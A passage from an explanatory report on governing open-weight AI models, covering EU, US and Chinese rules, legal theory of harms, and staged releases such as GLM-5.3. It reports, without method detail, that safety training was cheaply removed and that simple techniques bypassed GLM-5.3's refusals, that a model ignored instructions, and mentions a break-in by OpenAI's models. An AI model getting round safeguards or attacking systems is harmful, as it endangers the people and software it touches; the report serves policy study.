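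The Act has stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose exceptional capabilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. Their developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the criteria, which can happen during training. They must also test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for a safety report before they place the model on the market. These steps give officials some warning, but developers do not need the Commission's approval before they publish a model.

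The Code also requires developers to protect the weights from theft until they publish or securely delete them. A model is exempt if a more capable one is already available for download. Like the American rule on closed weights, this exemption is based on the idea that security is pointless once people can get something better for free. One developer's release can therefore reduce the precautions that others have to take.

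### Which open models the EU exempts

Article 53 of the Act exempts open-source developers from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets people use, change and share it, and publish the weights with information about the model's architecture and use. The developer must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Commission's power to request a recall also covers open-source models.

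A model with systemic risk loses the exemption. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate for the main phase of training a language model is

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Z.ai states that GLM-5, on which GLM-5.2 builds, uses 40 billion of its weights at a time and that it trained the model on 28.5 trillion tokens. This gives about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly two-thirds of the EU's threshold. Later training for GLM-5.2 added to the total, but would have had to increase it by nearly half to trigger the presumption.

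The best open-weight model of June 2026 may therefore have kept the exemption, at least at first. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, based on its capabilities or number of users. But a designation made after the weights are public can affect the developer's later conduct, not the release.

### When does someone who modifies a model become its provider?

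The European Commission has to decide whom to approach about a derivative model. According to its *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. The new provider's duties concern the modification, so it does not have to document training that another company carried out.

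This rule spares small companies that adapt a model to their own needs, but it also spares people who make a model more dangerous, because that usually takes very little computing. Meta used about 1.7 million chip-hours to train Llama 2 70B. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, a third of that would cost about $1.1 million, more than 5,000 times the $200 that researchers needed to undo the chat version's safety training. The person who removes a model's safeguards would rarely become its provider, so the Commission could not use Article 93 to ask that person for a recall. It could approach the original developer, who may not know that the derivative exists.

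Other laws may still apply to that person, including criminal law if they help someone commit an offence. A company that sells a chatbot based on the derivative remains responsible for the chatbot as an AI system.

### The shutdown duty that California rejected

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers, before training their most powerful models, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of them. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train.

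The bill's full shutdown requirement covered only training, and copies and derivatives that the developer controlled. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, narrowed the requirement after open-source developers objected to being held responsible for models on other people's computers. Meta, for example, would have had to be able to shut down a covered Llama model on its own servers, but not other people's copies.

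SB 1047 would have affected open-weight models mainly by barring developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon. When testing a model, developers would also have had to consider what people could do by modifying it. Developers of open-weight models would therefore have had to decide before publication whether safeguards that users could remove were good enough.

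Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security by focusing on the largest and most expensive models, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

California then passed SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that, much like SB 1047, would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that ban and left the act similar to SB 53, though it is not yet in force.

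| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in 2027 |
| Before release | Test the model, and withhold it if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Publish a safety framework |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
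| Shutdown | Copies the developer controls | No duty | No duty |
| Copies other people hold | No duty | No duty | No duty |

SB 53 treats releasing weights as deployment, which it defines to include making a model available for others to modify or copy. A large developer must therefore publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment by the time it releases the weights. The developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, but the state cannot stop it from releasing a model that it has honestly described as risky.

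The duty to report incidents works less well for open-weight models. Under SB 53, the reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that cannot see how people use its model may have little to report.

Both state laws also use the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Training GLM-5 took about a fifteenth of that by the estimate above, so GLM-5.2 probably falls outside them. Even if the laws applied, they would be difficult to enforce against a company in Beijing.

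### Federal policy: watch first, review some

In July 2024 NTIA advised the US government to monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones. It proposed that the government collect evidence about risks, compare it with preset thresholds, and act if a model crossed them, possibly by restricting access to weights.

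If officials monitor only published models and discover that one gives substantial help with biological weapons, they can restrict only its successors, because the published weights cannot be recalled. Monitoring is more useful if officials also study closed models. The best open models have tended to reach similar abilities within about a year, which leaves officials some time to act before anyone publishes comparable weights, provided they have the legal power and are willing to use it.

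The Trump administration has since moved towards testing before release. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, an executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary review of advanced models' cybersecurity risks that gives the government 30 days of access before launch. The order expressly avoids creating a licensing system, but MacCarthy calls the review voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses could face export controls like those imposed on Anthropic.

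In August, MacCarthy reported that the review "apparently" excludes open-weight models, after the chipmaker Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies led a campaign against possible restrictions on Chinese open models. The exclusion is hard to confirm because the government has kept the framework secret. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

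If MacCarthy is right, the government reviews models that developers can still correct after launch and skips those they cannot. For example, the review is meant to cover closed models such as Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, but version 1.2 would escape it because Meta intends to publish the weights. Irreversibility would seem to make open models the higher priority for review, though the case for restricting them also depends on their benefits and on what people can already do with other models.

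### China reviews services before launch

China has the most extensive pre-launch approval system, but it applies to services rather than to the publication of weights. A company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must pass a security assessment and file its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that companies had completed filings for more than 700 models by the end of 2025. The regulator can fine or suspend a provider that breaks the rules, so it has much the same control over a hosted service as the US government exercised over Anthropic.

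China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt organisations that develop it without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory that only posts weights for others to download therefore has a good argument that it does not need to make a filing. Most large Chinese developers also run a public service, so the regulator has probably assessed some version of the model. That assessment concentrates on the service's output, including politically forbidden content, but anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to produce different output.

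China's AI Safety Governance Framework deals with open weights more directly, but it is guidance and creates no duty to recall a model. Version 2.0, from September 2025, warned that flaws in an open-source model can spread to the models built on it, and that publishing a model can make it easier for criminals to train harmful models. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026.

Chinese regulators also have little power over foreign users of Chinese models. In June 2026 the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. If Alibaba later found a dangerous flaw in Qwen, the Chinese authorities could order the company to fix or suspend its services in China. But the city, and everyone who had downloaded its model, would decide whether to fix their own copies or stop using them.

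## Why do the three bodies of law respond differently?

Suppose a company called Northgate publishes the weights of a language model, and outside testers then discover that the model can give the home address of Ana, who moved to escape a violent former partner. They also find that it can reproduce most of a novel by Ben, and that it can help someone with laboratory training make a biological weapon in ways that nothing else available to that person could. Northgate knew none of this. For simplicity, assume that the company is based in the EU, that a court would treat the weights as a copy of the novel, and that the model has "systemic risk" under the EU AI Act.

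Every download spreads all three, but copyright, privacy and safety law respond differently, largely because money can compensate for some harms better than others. It could make up for most of Ben's loss, only part of Ana's, and almost none of the damage from a biological attack.

### A right to refuse or a right to be paid

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, a classic of American legal theory, distinguished three ways in which the law can protect a right:

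- Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants the right must buy it from its holder at a price the holder accepts. The holder has a veto.
- Under a *liability rule*, someone may take or destroy the right if they pay a price that a court or other public body sets. The holder cannot refuse, even if they would have asked for more.
- If a right is *inalienable*, the holder may not sell it, at least in some circumstances.

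The law can protect the same right in different ways depending on the situation. A homeowner can turn down any private buyer, but the government can take the house for a road if it pays compensation.

A veto can block deals that would benefit everyone. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town that wants to turn 1,000 plots of land into a park. The owners value their plots at $8,000 each, or $8 million in total, and the park is worth $10 million to the townspeople. The sale may still fail because each owner has a reason to hold out for a share of the extra $2 million. A developer whose model has memorised 500 books has the same problem with 500 authors. If a court sets the price, nobody can hold out, but the court may undervalue a plot whose owner is deeply attached to it.

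Ben's copyright lets him refuse to license his novel, but American courts do not always enforce that refusal. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) explains that an owner who wants a permanent injunction must show, among other things, an irreparable injury for which damages would be inadequate. Where an injunction would be disproportionate, a court might order a continuing royalty instead, and reserve destruction of the model for exceptional cases such as wilful and continued infringement. The royalty would replace Ben's right to refuse with a right to be paid. Authors and publishers regularly sell licences, so a court could use those prices to set the royalty.

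Ana also has something close to a veto, since she can object to Northgate's use of her data and ask for erasure. Her right is stronger than Ben's in one respect, because people can withdraw their consent to the use of their personal data, whereas an author who sells a licence is normally bound by it.

Compensation suits Ana less well. The GDPR entitles people to damages, including for distress, but keeping her address from a violent man has no market price. In a case about data that strangers had collected from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in November 2024 that losing control of personal data is itself a harm, and suggested that about €100 might be appropriate for it. Ana could claim more for the cost of moving again, but a payment would not stop the remaining copies from revealing where she lives.

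The weapon capability puts everyone at risk, and Northgate could never negotiate with everyone. Calabresi and Melamed discuss a similar case, in which a landowner wants to sell to a polluter. They argue that if the sale would harm so many neighbours that no buyer could afford to compensate them, forbidding it is more efficient than calculating the price. They add that pollution may leave future generations with a hazard they are "powerless to reverse". California's SB 1047 followed the same logic. It would have banned the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and no payment would have made such a release lawful.

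Publishing a model weakens every veto over what it contains. Ana and Ben can still refuse permission, but they can't enforce that refusal against copies they cannot find. In practice they can only claim money, as if the law had given them only a liability rule from the start.

Calabresi and Melamed asked why the law doesn't just charge a thief the value of what he stole. They answered that anyone could then force an owner to sell at a price the owner never accepted, so the penalty has to exceed the value of the goods. By the same reasoning, a developer that knowingly published Ben's novel in its weights should pay more than an ordinary licence fee. Northgate is more like a careless driver, who could not have bargained with his victims because he did not know who they would be. But Northgate could have tested for memorised books before it published the model, so its ignorance is a weaker excuse.

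### Rules in advance or payment afterwards

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell asked when the law should set safety rules in advance and when it should let people act and make them pay for any harm. He identified four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay for the harm, whether they might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

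Liability often makes good use of knowledge and keeps costs down, because a developer usually knows its own model better than an official does and courts have work to do only if something goes wrong. Shavell (2008) adds in *Liability for Accidents* that liability also draws on what victims know, which helps when they are the first to notice the harm.

Its weaknesses are clearest in a formula. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumes that a company chooses how much to spend on precautions so as to minimise its own expected costs. With slightly different letters, these are

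*x* + *p*(*x*) × *s* × min(*h*, *y*),

where *x* is spending on precautions, *p*(*x*) is the chance of harm at that level of spending, *s* is the chance that a victim sues, *h* is the size of the harm and *y* is what the company owns. The term min(*h*, *y*) means whichever of the two is smaller, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. The cost to society is *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. The company therefore has the right incentive only if victims are certain to sue and it can afford to pay them in full.

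The next table applies this to Northgate, which has assets of $100 million. All the figures are invented.

| | Harm | Chance of a lawsuit | Expected payment if the harm occurs | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's novel | $20,000 | 80% | $16,000 | 80% |
| Ana's address | $50,000 | 10% | $5,000 | 10% |
| A biological attack | $10 billion | 20% | $20 million | 0.2% |

Suppose the release creates a 1% chance of an attack, and Northgate could halve that chance with $1 million of extra testing. The testing would reduce society's expected loss by $50 million but Northgate's expected damages by only $100,000, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the company no financial reason to pay for it.

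Higher damages can sometimes correct this. Shavell's 2008 article implies that courts should award ten times the harm if only one victim in ten sues. That would give Northgate the right incentive to protect people like Ana, but the EU's Court of Justice has held that damages under the GDPR may only compensate, not punish, so fines from data protection authorities have to make up the difference. Neither fines nor higher damages would help much with a biological attack, because Northgate would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the harm.

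Victims of an attack might not know whom to sue. Tse and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models cannot trace misuse to its source, and that users can remove any labels that mark a model's output as AI-generated. Casper and colleagues add that accountability becomes harder to settle as more people contribute to a model. If someone retrained Northgate's model before the attacker used it, Northgate would blame that person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear who should be held accountable in such cases.

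*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which opposes restrictions on open weights, acknowledges that liability creates incentives for commercial actors but does not address non-commercial misuse. A company that sells a modified model may face product liability in the EU, but the prospect of paying damages is unlikely to deter someone who plans mass murder.

Shavell concludes that combining the two systems is often best. The law can set a minimum standard, and the threat of lawsuits will lead riskier companies to exceed it. But if the chance of a lawsuit or the company's assets are low enough, liability adds nothing and only the standard offers protection. On the figures above, liability could deal with most of Ben's claim, Ana needs both systems, and the public has to rely almost entirely on rules that apply before release.

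Advance rules also have a drawback. In Shavell's model, the regulator cannot tell which companies are riskier, so it sets one standard that is too strict for some and too lax for others. Licensing every open-weight model would burden the developers of thousands of harmless models to catch a few like Northgate's. Evaluating individual models can help regulators identify the riskier ones, and a government may also know things that developers don't, such as what terrorist groups are trying to build.

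### One order after a day, another after a year

Suppose 200 people have downloaded Northgate's model one day after its release, all from the same host. After a year, the total is two million downloads, and people have published 400 derivatives on a dozen sites. The table compares an order that takes effect on the second day with one that takes effect after a year. An order within a day would be very fast for any legal system, though the American order against Anthropic in June 2026 came only three days after the models' release.

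| | Ana's address | Ben's novel | The weapon capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can complain | Ana; a data protection authority can also act without her | Ben, or his publisher if it owns the rights | The European Commission; victims can sue only after an attack |
| Against whom | Northgate, hosts, and companies that use the model | Northgate, hosts, and companies that use the model | Northgate, and companies with products based on the model; prosecutors can charge an attacker |
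| Order after one day | Stops the supply; 200 people may hold the address, probably without knowing it | Stops the supply before Ben has lost many sales | Keeps the model from almost everyone, unless an attacker was among the first 200 |
| Order after one year | Northgate issues a corrected model and some businesses adopt it; old copies still reveal the address | Northgate pays damages and either stops the supply or buys a licence | Some casual users give up; a capable attacker can still find a copy |
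| Harm that remains | Ana is at risk until she moves again | Some lost sales, which money can largely cover | A small chance of a disaster that nobody could pay for |

A fast order helps in all three areas of law, but the harm from delay differs. Ben can collect compensation for a year of lost sales at the end of that year. For Ana and the public, delay lets copies spread to people whom no later order will reach.

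The harms also fade at different rates. Ana's address stops being dangerous when she moves, though moving puts much of the burden of Northgate's mistake on her. Copyright in the novel generally lasts until 70 years after Ben's death, but most books sell best when they are new. The weapon capability remains dangerous until medicine and public health can cope with the weapons it helps people make.

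Other models may also catch up, which would make an order against Northgate less useful. According to Zhang, OpenAI found before releasing gpt-oss-120b that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, both open-weight, did about as well. If several public models offer the same dangerous help, withdrawing one changes little. But Ana's address may be only in Northgate's model.

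Correcting the model would also affect the three claims differently. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) argues that unlearning and output filters do not cancel a developer's liability for copying works without permission during training, because that act is already complete. Northgate could therefore remove every sentence of the novel from the model and still owe Ben money. A safety regulator mainly cares about what people can do with the model from now on. Correcting every copy would leave the regulator little to ask for, but that is impossible once the weights are released.

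### What is it worth to remove most of the copies?

Hosts may manage to delete most public copies of Northgate's model and miss the rest. The value of this depends on how hard people are willing to look. If *m* public copies remain and someone has a chance *f* of finding any particular one, independently of the others, their chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*.

In a hypothetical case, a casual user has a 0.1% chance of finding each copy, and a determined attacker who searches archives and asks in private forums has a 10% chance.

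| Copies left | Casual user finds one | Determined attacker finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 50 | 5% | 99.5% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 41% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% |

Deleting 950 of 1,000 copies cuts a casual user's chance of finding one by more than nine-tenths but hardly affects an attacker's. Ben benefits from almost every deletion, because a reader who can't easily find the model is more likely to buy the book, though the gain may be small, since pirated novels are easier to get than the model. The public gets little protection from the weapon capability until almost every copy is gone.

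Ana's case falls in between. Deletion protects her well against strangers who might find her address by chance. But her former partner may search as persistently as a terrorist would, and he also needs only one copy. Privacy harm therefore doesn't always shrink in proportion to the number of copies, so an authority should consider who is likely to search for the information.

One objection is that most people who misuse models use whatever copies are easy to find, so removing those copies prevents most misuse. This is probably right for sexual deepfakes, where many users rely on a few websites.

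For catastrophic misuse, preventing most incidents may not prevent most of the harm. Suppose 1,000 opportunists would each do $10,000 of damage if they found Northgate's model, and one capable attacker who found it would have a 1% chance of doing $10 billion. Using the table's figures, deleting 950 copies prevents 92% of the opportunists' incidents but only 6% of the expected harm from both groups.

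The result depends heavily on the 1% figure, which is invented. If the attacker's chance of success were one in a million, the opportunists would account for nearly all the expected harm and the objection would succeed. So the disagreement is over whether some people could carry out an attack with the model's help but not without it.

There is little evidence on this. Tse and colleagues argue that misuse of the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and retraining such models takes expensive hardware and expertise. They infer this from costs, not from a count of incidents. Their argument supports both sides, because it suggests that few people could misuse these models but also that a takedown is least likely to stop those few. Some of them may have enough skill and money to do without the model.

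Tse and colleagues also note that one person who modifies a model can distribute a version with weakened safeguards to many people. Opportunists may therefore depend on work that only a skilled person could do. Quickly removing that person's upload could prevent a good deal of harm, even if they keep a copy.

### Where the three aims conflict

Ana wants Northgate to delete the old weights, but Ben may need them to prove that the model memorised his novel. The GDPR's right to erasure does not apply where an organisation needs the data for a legal claim, so Northgate could keep one locked copy for the court and stop using the model for anything else.

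The conflict between preserving evidence and deleting personal data is sharper for records that only one company holds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists orders to preserve evidence among the consequences of the copyright lawsuits against AI companies. In May 2025, the judge handling evidence in The New York Times' case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the case. Its duty to keep saving new conversations ended that September. The irreversibility of a release makes this problem easier to solve, because a plaintiff can download the published model as evidence.

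Privacy and safety also conflict over monitoring. Toh and Jain count private, local use among the benefits of open weights, but it also hides abuse from the developer. Someone in Ana's position could ask a local model about restraining orders without telling any company where she lives, and an attacker asking about pathogens would have the same privacy. Requiring downloaders to register would help Northgate send out warnings later, but it would also create a store of personal data that someone could steal or a hostile government could demand.

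Ana could be worse off if Northgate buys a licence from Ben. His takedown notice may be the quickest way to get the model off a large site, and while the model is down, fewer people can obtain Ana's address or the weapon capability. After the sale, he would no longer have a reason to object, and the model may go back up. Ana would keep her rights, but she would have to persuade the host to act on a privacy complaint, which is harder to assess than Ben's notice.

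Warnings create another conflict. Ana and Ben both benefit if Northgate tells everyone who holds the model to replace it, provided the notice does not name Ana. But if the notice explains that the model can help make a biological weapon, attackers also learn which file to save. The Commission could ask hosts to remove the model quietly, but hosts would normally have to tell uploaders why, and an uploader who disagrees can publish the reasons.

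## Does releasing a model in stages keep the decision open?

Releasing a model in stages keeps the decision open as long as the weights stay with the developer, because the developer can still pause, go back a step or cancel. Once outsiders have the weights, even a short list of approved researchers, the developer depends on every one of them not to pass the file on. A few weeks or months of restricted access can still be valuable if someone uses the time to find out what the model can do and would hold the model back if the results were bad enough.

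### The steps between internal use and public weights

Developers can combine these steps in different ways, and most skip some of them.

| Step | What the developer can learn | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | How the model scores on tests of dangerous abilities, with and without its safeguards | Yes |
| Hosted access for vetted testers | What specialists can make the model do, and what defenders should fix first | Yes, by closing accounts |
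| Hosted access for the public | How people actually use and misuse the model | Yes, although users keep the outputs |
| Hosted fine-tuning | What people can turn the model into by retraining it | Yes, if the retrained versions stay on the developer's servers |
| Gated download | What approved users do on their own machines, as far as they report it | Not reliably, since any of them can keep or share the file |
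| Full publication | What people choose to make public | No |

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach of this kind and argues against treating openness as a goal in itself when nobody has shown how to achieve it safely.

Even while a model is hosted, its release has some effects that ending access can't undo. A tester who has used the model to find a software flaw still knows about the flaw after losing access. Users can also save the model's answers and train other models on them. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the American start-up Thinking Machines did this with open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training its own model, Inkling. The technique needs only a model's outputs, so it can work on hosted models too, although most developers' terms forbid it.

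In hosted fine-tuning, the least familiar step, the developer keeps the weights on its servers but lets customers retrain the model there with their own data. Thinking Machines argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that this provides most of the benefits of openness while the provider can still monitor customers and cut them off. The company sells such a service, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. It concedes that retraining allows more misuse than ordinary hosted access.

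Because a developer can't monitor downloaded copies, it has to study how people use the model during the hosted steps.

### GPT-2 and LLaMA

Three well-known models reached the public in stages, by quite different routes.

| | GPT-2 | LLaMA | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI, 2019 | Meta, 2023 | Z.ai, 2026 |
| Design | Publish larger and larger versions | Send the weights to approved researchers | Hosted access for security partners, then for more users, then public weights |
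| From announcement to public weights | Almost nine months for the largest version | About a week | About two weeks |
| How the weights became public | OpenAI published them | Someone leaked them | Z.ai published them |

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and withheld the largest version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It immediately published a version with 124 million weights, then one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November.

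Outside researchers used the time to study the model. A team at Cornell found that readers gave text from the largest version a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse and built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest version's text.

Each of these releases was irreversible, so publishing the smaller versions kept open only the decision about the larger ones. Keeping that decision open is useful if a larger model does much the same as a smaller one, only better, as the Cornell scores suggest for GPT-2. If a dangerous ability appears only in the largest version, releasing the smaller ones first will not reveal it.

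People outside OpenAI could also train such a model. In August 2019 two graduates of Brown University published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. By November, OpenAI would have kept little from the public by refusing to publish its model.

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered its weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Restricting access this way is fragile because a single leak defeats it. If 1,000 people receive a file and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 63%.

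Meta could learn little about the model in that week. By mid-March, researchers at Stanford had spent less than $600 retraining the smallest version to follow instructions, which showed how easily people could adapt the model. In July, Meta let almost anyone download LLaMA's successor.

### Why Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai said it needed time to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners used the model first, in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access through its API and finally published the weights.

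Tse and colleagues present this as an example of a developer choosing a suitable release channel rather than only deciding whether to release. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, told Reuters he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds. Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote that framework together, so neither judgement is independent.

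Z.ai calls the model's hacking ability "emergent" on its download page, *GLM-5.3*, and writes that it developed faster than expected. But Axios reports that the company deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise. The ability therefore can't have been a complete surprise, though it may well have turned out stronger than Z.ai planned.

The page gives these results from Z.ai's own tests:

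| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into working attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: attacks built, out of 869 tasks, with a six-hour limit | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

Z.ai calls Anthropic's model Fable 5, while Baptista and Chen, writing for Reuters, call it Mythos 5. If it was Fable 5, its stronger safeguards could have affected its scores.

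GLM-5.3 was hardly better at finding flaws than models people could already download, such as DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which scored 83.3% on CyberGym. But none of the other Chinese models in Z.ai's comparison scored above 32.2% on ExploitBench, which tests building attacks. The delay therefore mattered mainly because GLM-5.3 could turn a known flaw into a working attack.

Later tests by outsiders support the claim of a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by the security firm Irregular, the model completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. Irregular had not recorded a better result from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex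 cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The model also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests.

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.ai had published in June, and all its gains come from further training. The delay therefore withheld only the results of that training. A group with enough money and skill could already have tried similar training on GLM-5.2.

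### Did anyone fix the flaws in time?

Z.ai used the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, working with security firms and universities. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names Tsinghua University and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab among the partners and lists Android, Windows and macOS among the affected systems. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that 1,097 of the flaws are of medium to high severity, whereas Axios describes more than 1,000 as high or critical.

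Before the weights came out, Z.ai's public ledger listed 53 of these flaws as disclosed and 2,383 as under embargo, according to news.baeke.info (2026). During an embargo, the finder keeps the details from the public while the software's maintainers prepare a fix. These numbers don't show how many flaws the maintainers had fixed by the release, because a flaw can be disclosed without being fixed.

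The developers are very unlikely to have fixed every flaw Z.ai found within two weeks. That would have taken 174 fixes a day, and users would still have had to install them. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives a company 90 days to fix one. Many of the flaws were probably still unfixed when anyone could download GLM-5.3 and use it to search for them again.

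Z.ai also meant to use the two weeks to strengthen safeguards. It had already added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Of these, only the refusal training comes with the downloaded weights.

### Anthropic's criticism and Z.ai's case for release

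Anthropic tested that training a month after the release. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated attacks. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards switched on. The Anthropic researchers concluded that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards and had significantly increased what malicious actors can do, though they accepted that the model can also help defenders.

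Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it benefits if customers and governments come to see powerful open weights as reckless. It also chose the techniques and the models for comparison. Both are good reasons for someone else to repeat the safeguard tests. There is less reason to doubt its findings about the model's abilities, since the Japanese institute and Irregular also found them strong. Fasano and colleagues also cite a September assessment by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

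Skilled users can retrain an open-weight model to comply, so stronger refusals would not have stopped them. But weak refusals let people without that skill misuse the model just by rewording a request.

Z.ai had argued for release in August, writing on X that if attackers can exploit an open world, defenders need an "open shield". It offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for flaws. It also acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

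The argument about defenders has some support. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models after safeguards on leading American models kept those models from helping. Restricting a model to vetted partners can shut out other defenders, including those who discover an attack and have no time to apply for access.

### How much time can holding back buy?

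Keeping a model closed protects the public from its dangerous abilities only until someone publishes the weights of a model that can do the same. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that the best open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

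AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for technically minded beginners to problems for experts with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The other kind of test measured whether a model could carry out a long attack by itself. In one, attacking a simulated company network of about 20 machines required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks, and they lack the active defenders a real attacker might face. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not tune its setup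 to maximize their performance.

American testers reached similar results. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found the model comparable to Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older, at hacking, and to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which is six months older, overall. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, so it did not need Z.ai's cooperation.

AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate how soon open models would match the unusually large jump in ability that came with Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building attacks. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That gap is within AISI's range, but the comparison covers only one ability.

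Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Anthropic's restrictions therefore gave defenders roughly five months, and Z.ai's added two weeks.

For a developer that does intend to publish, the time gained is

min(*h*, *r*),

where *h* is how long it holds the weights back and *r* is how long it takes someone else to publish an equally capable model. With GPT-2, *h* was almost nine months but *r* was only about six, if the Brown graduates' model was as good as they reported. OpenAI's last two and a half months of waiting gained little. With GLM-5.3, *h* was two weeks and nobody knows what *r* would have been. If other open developers had needed three months to catch up, Z.ai used less than a sixth of the time available.

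### When are the stages worth having?

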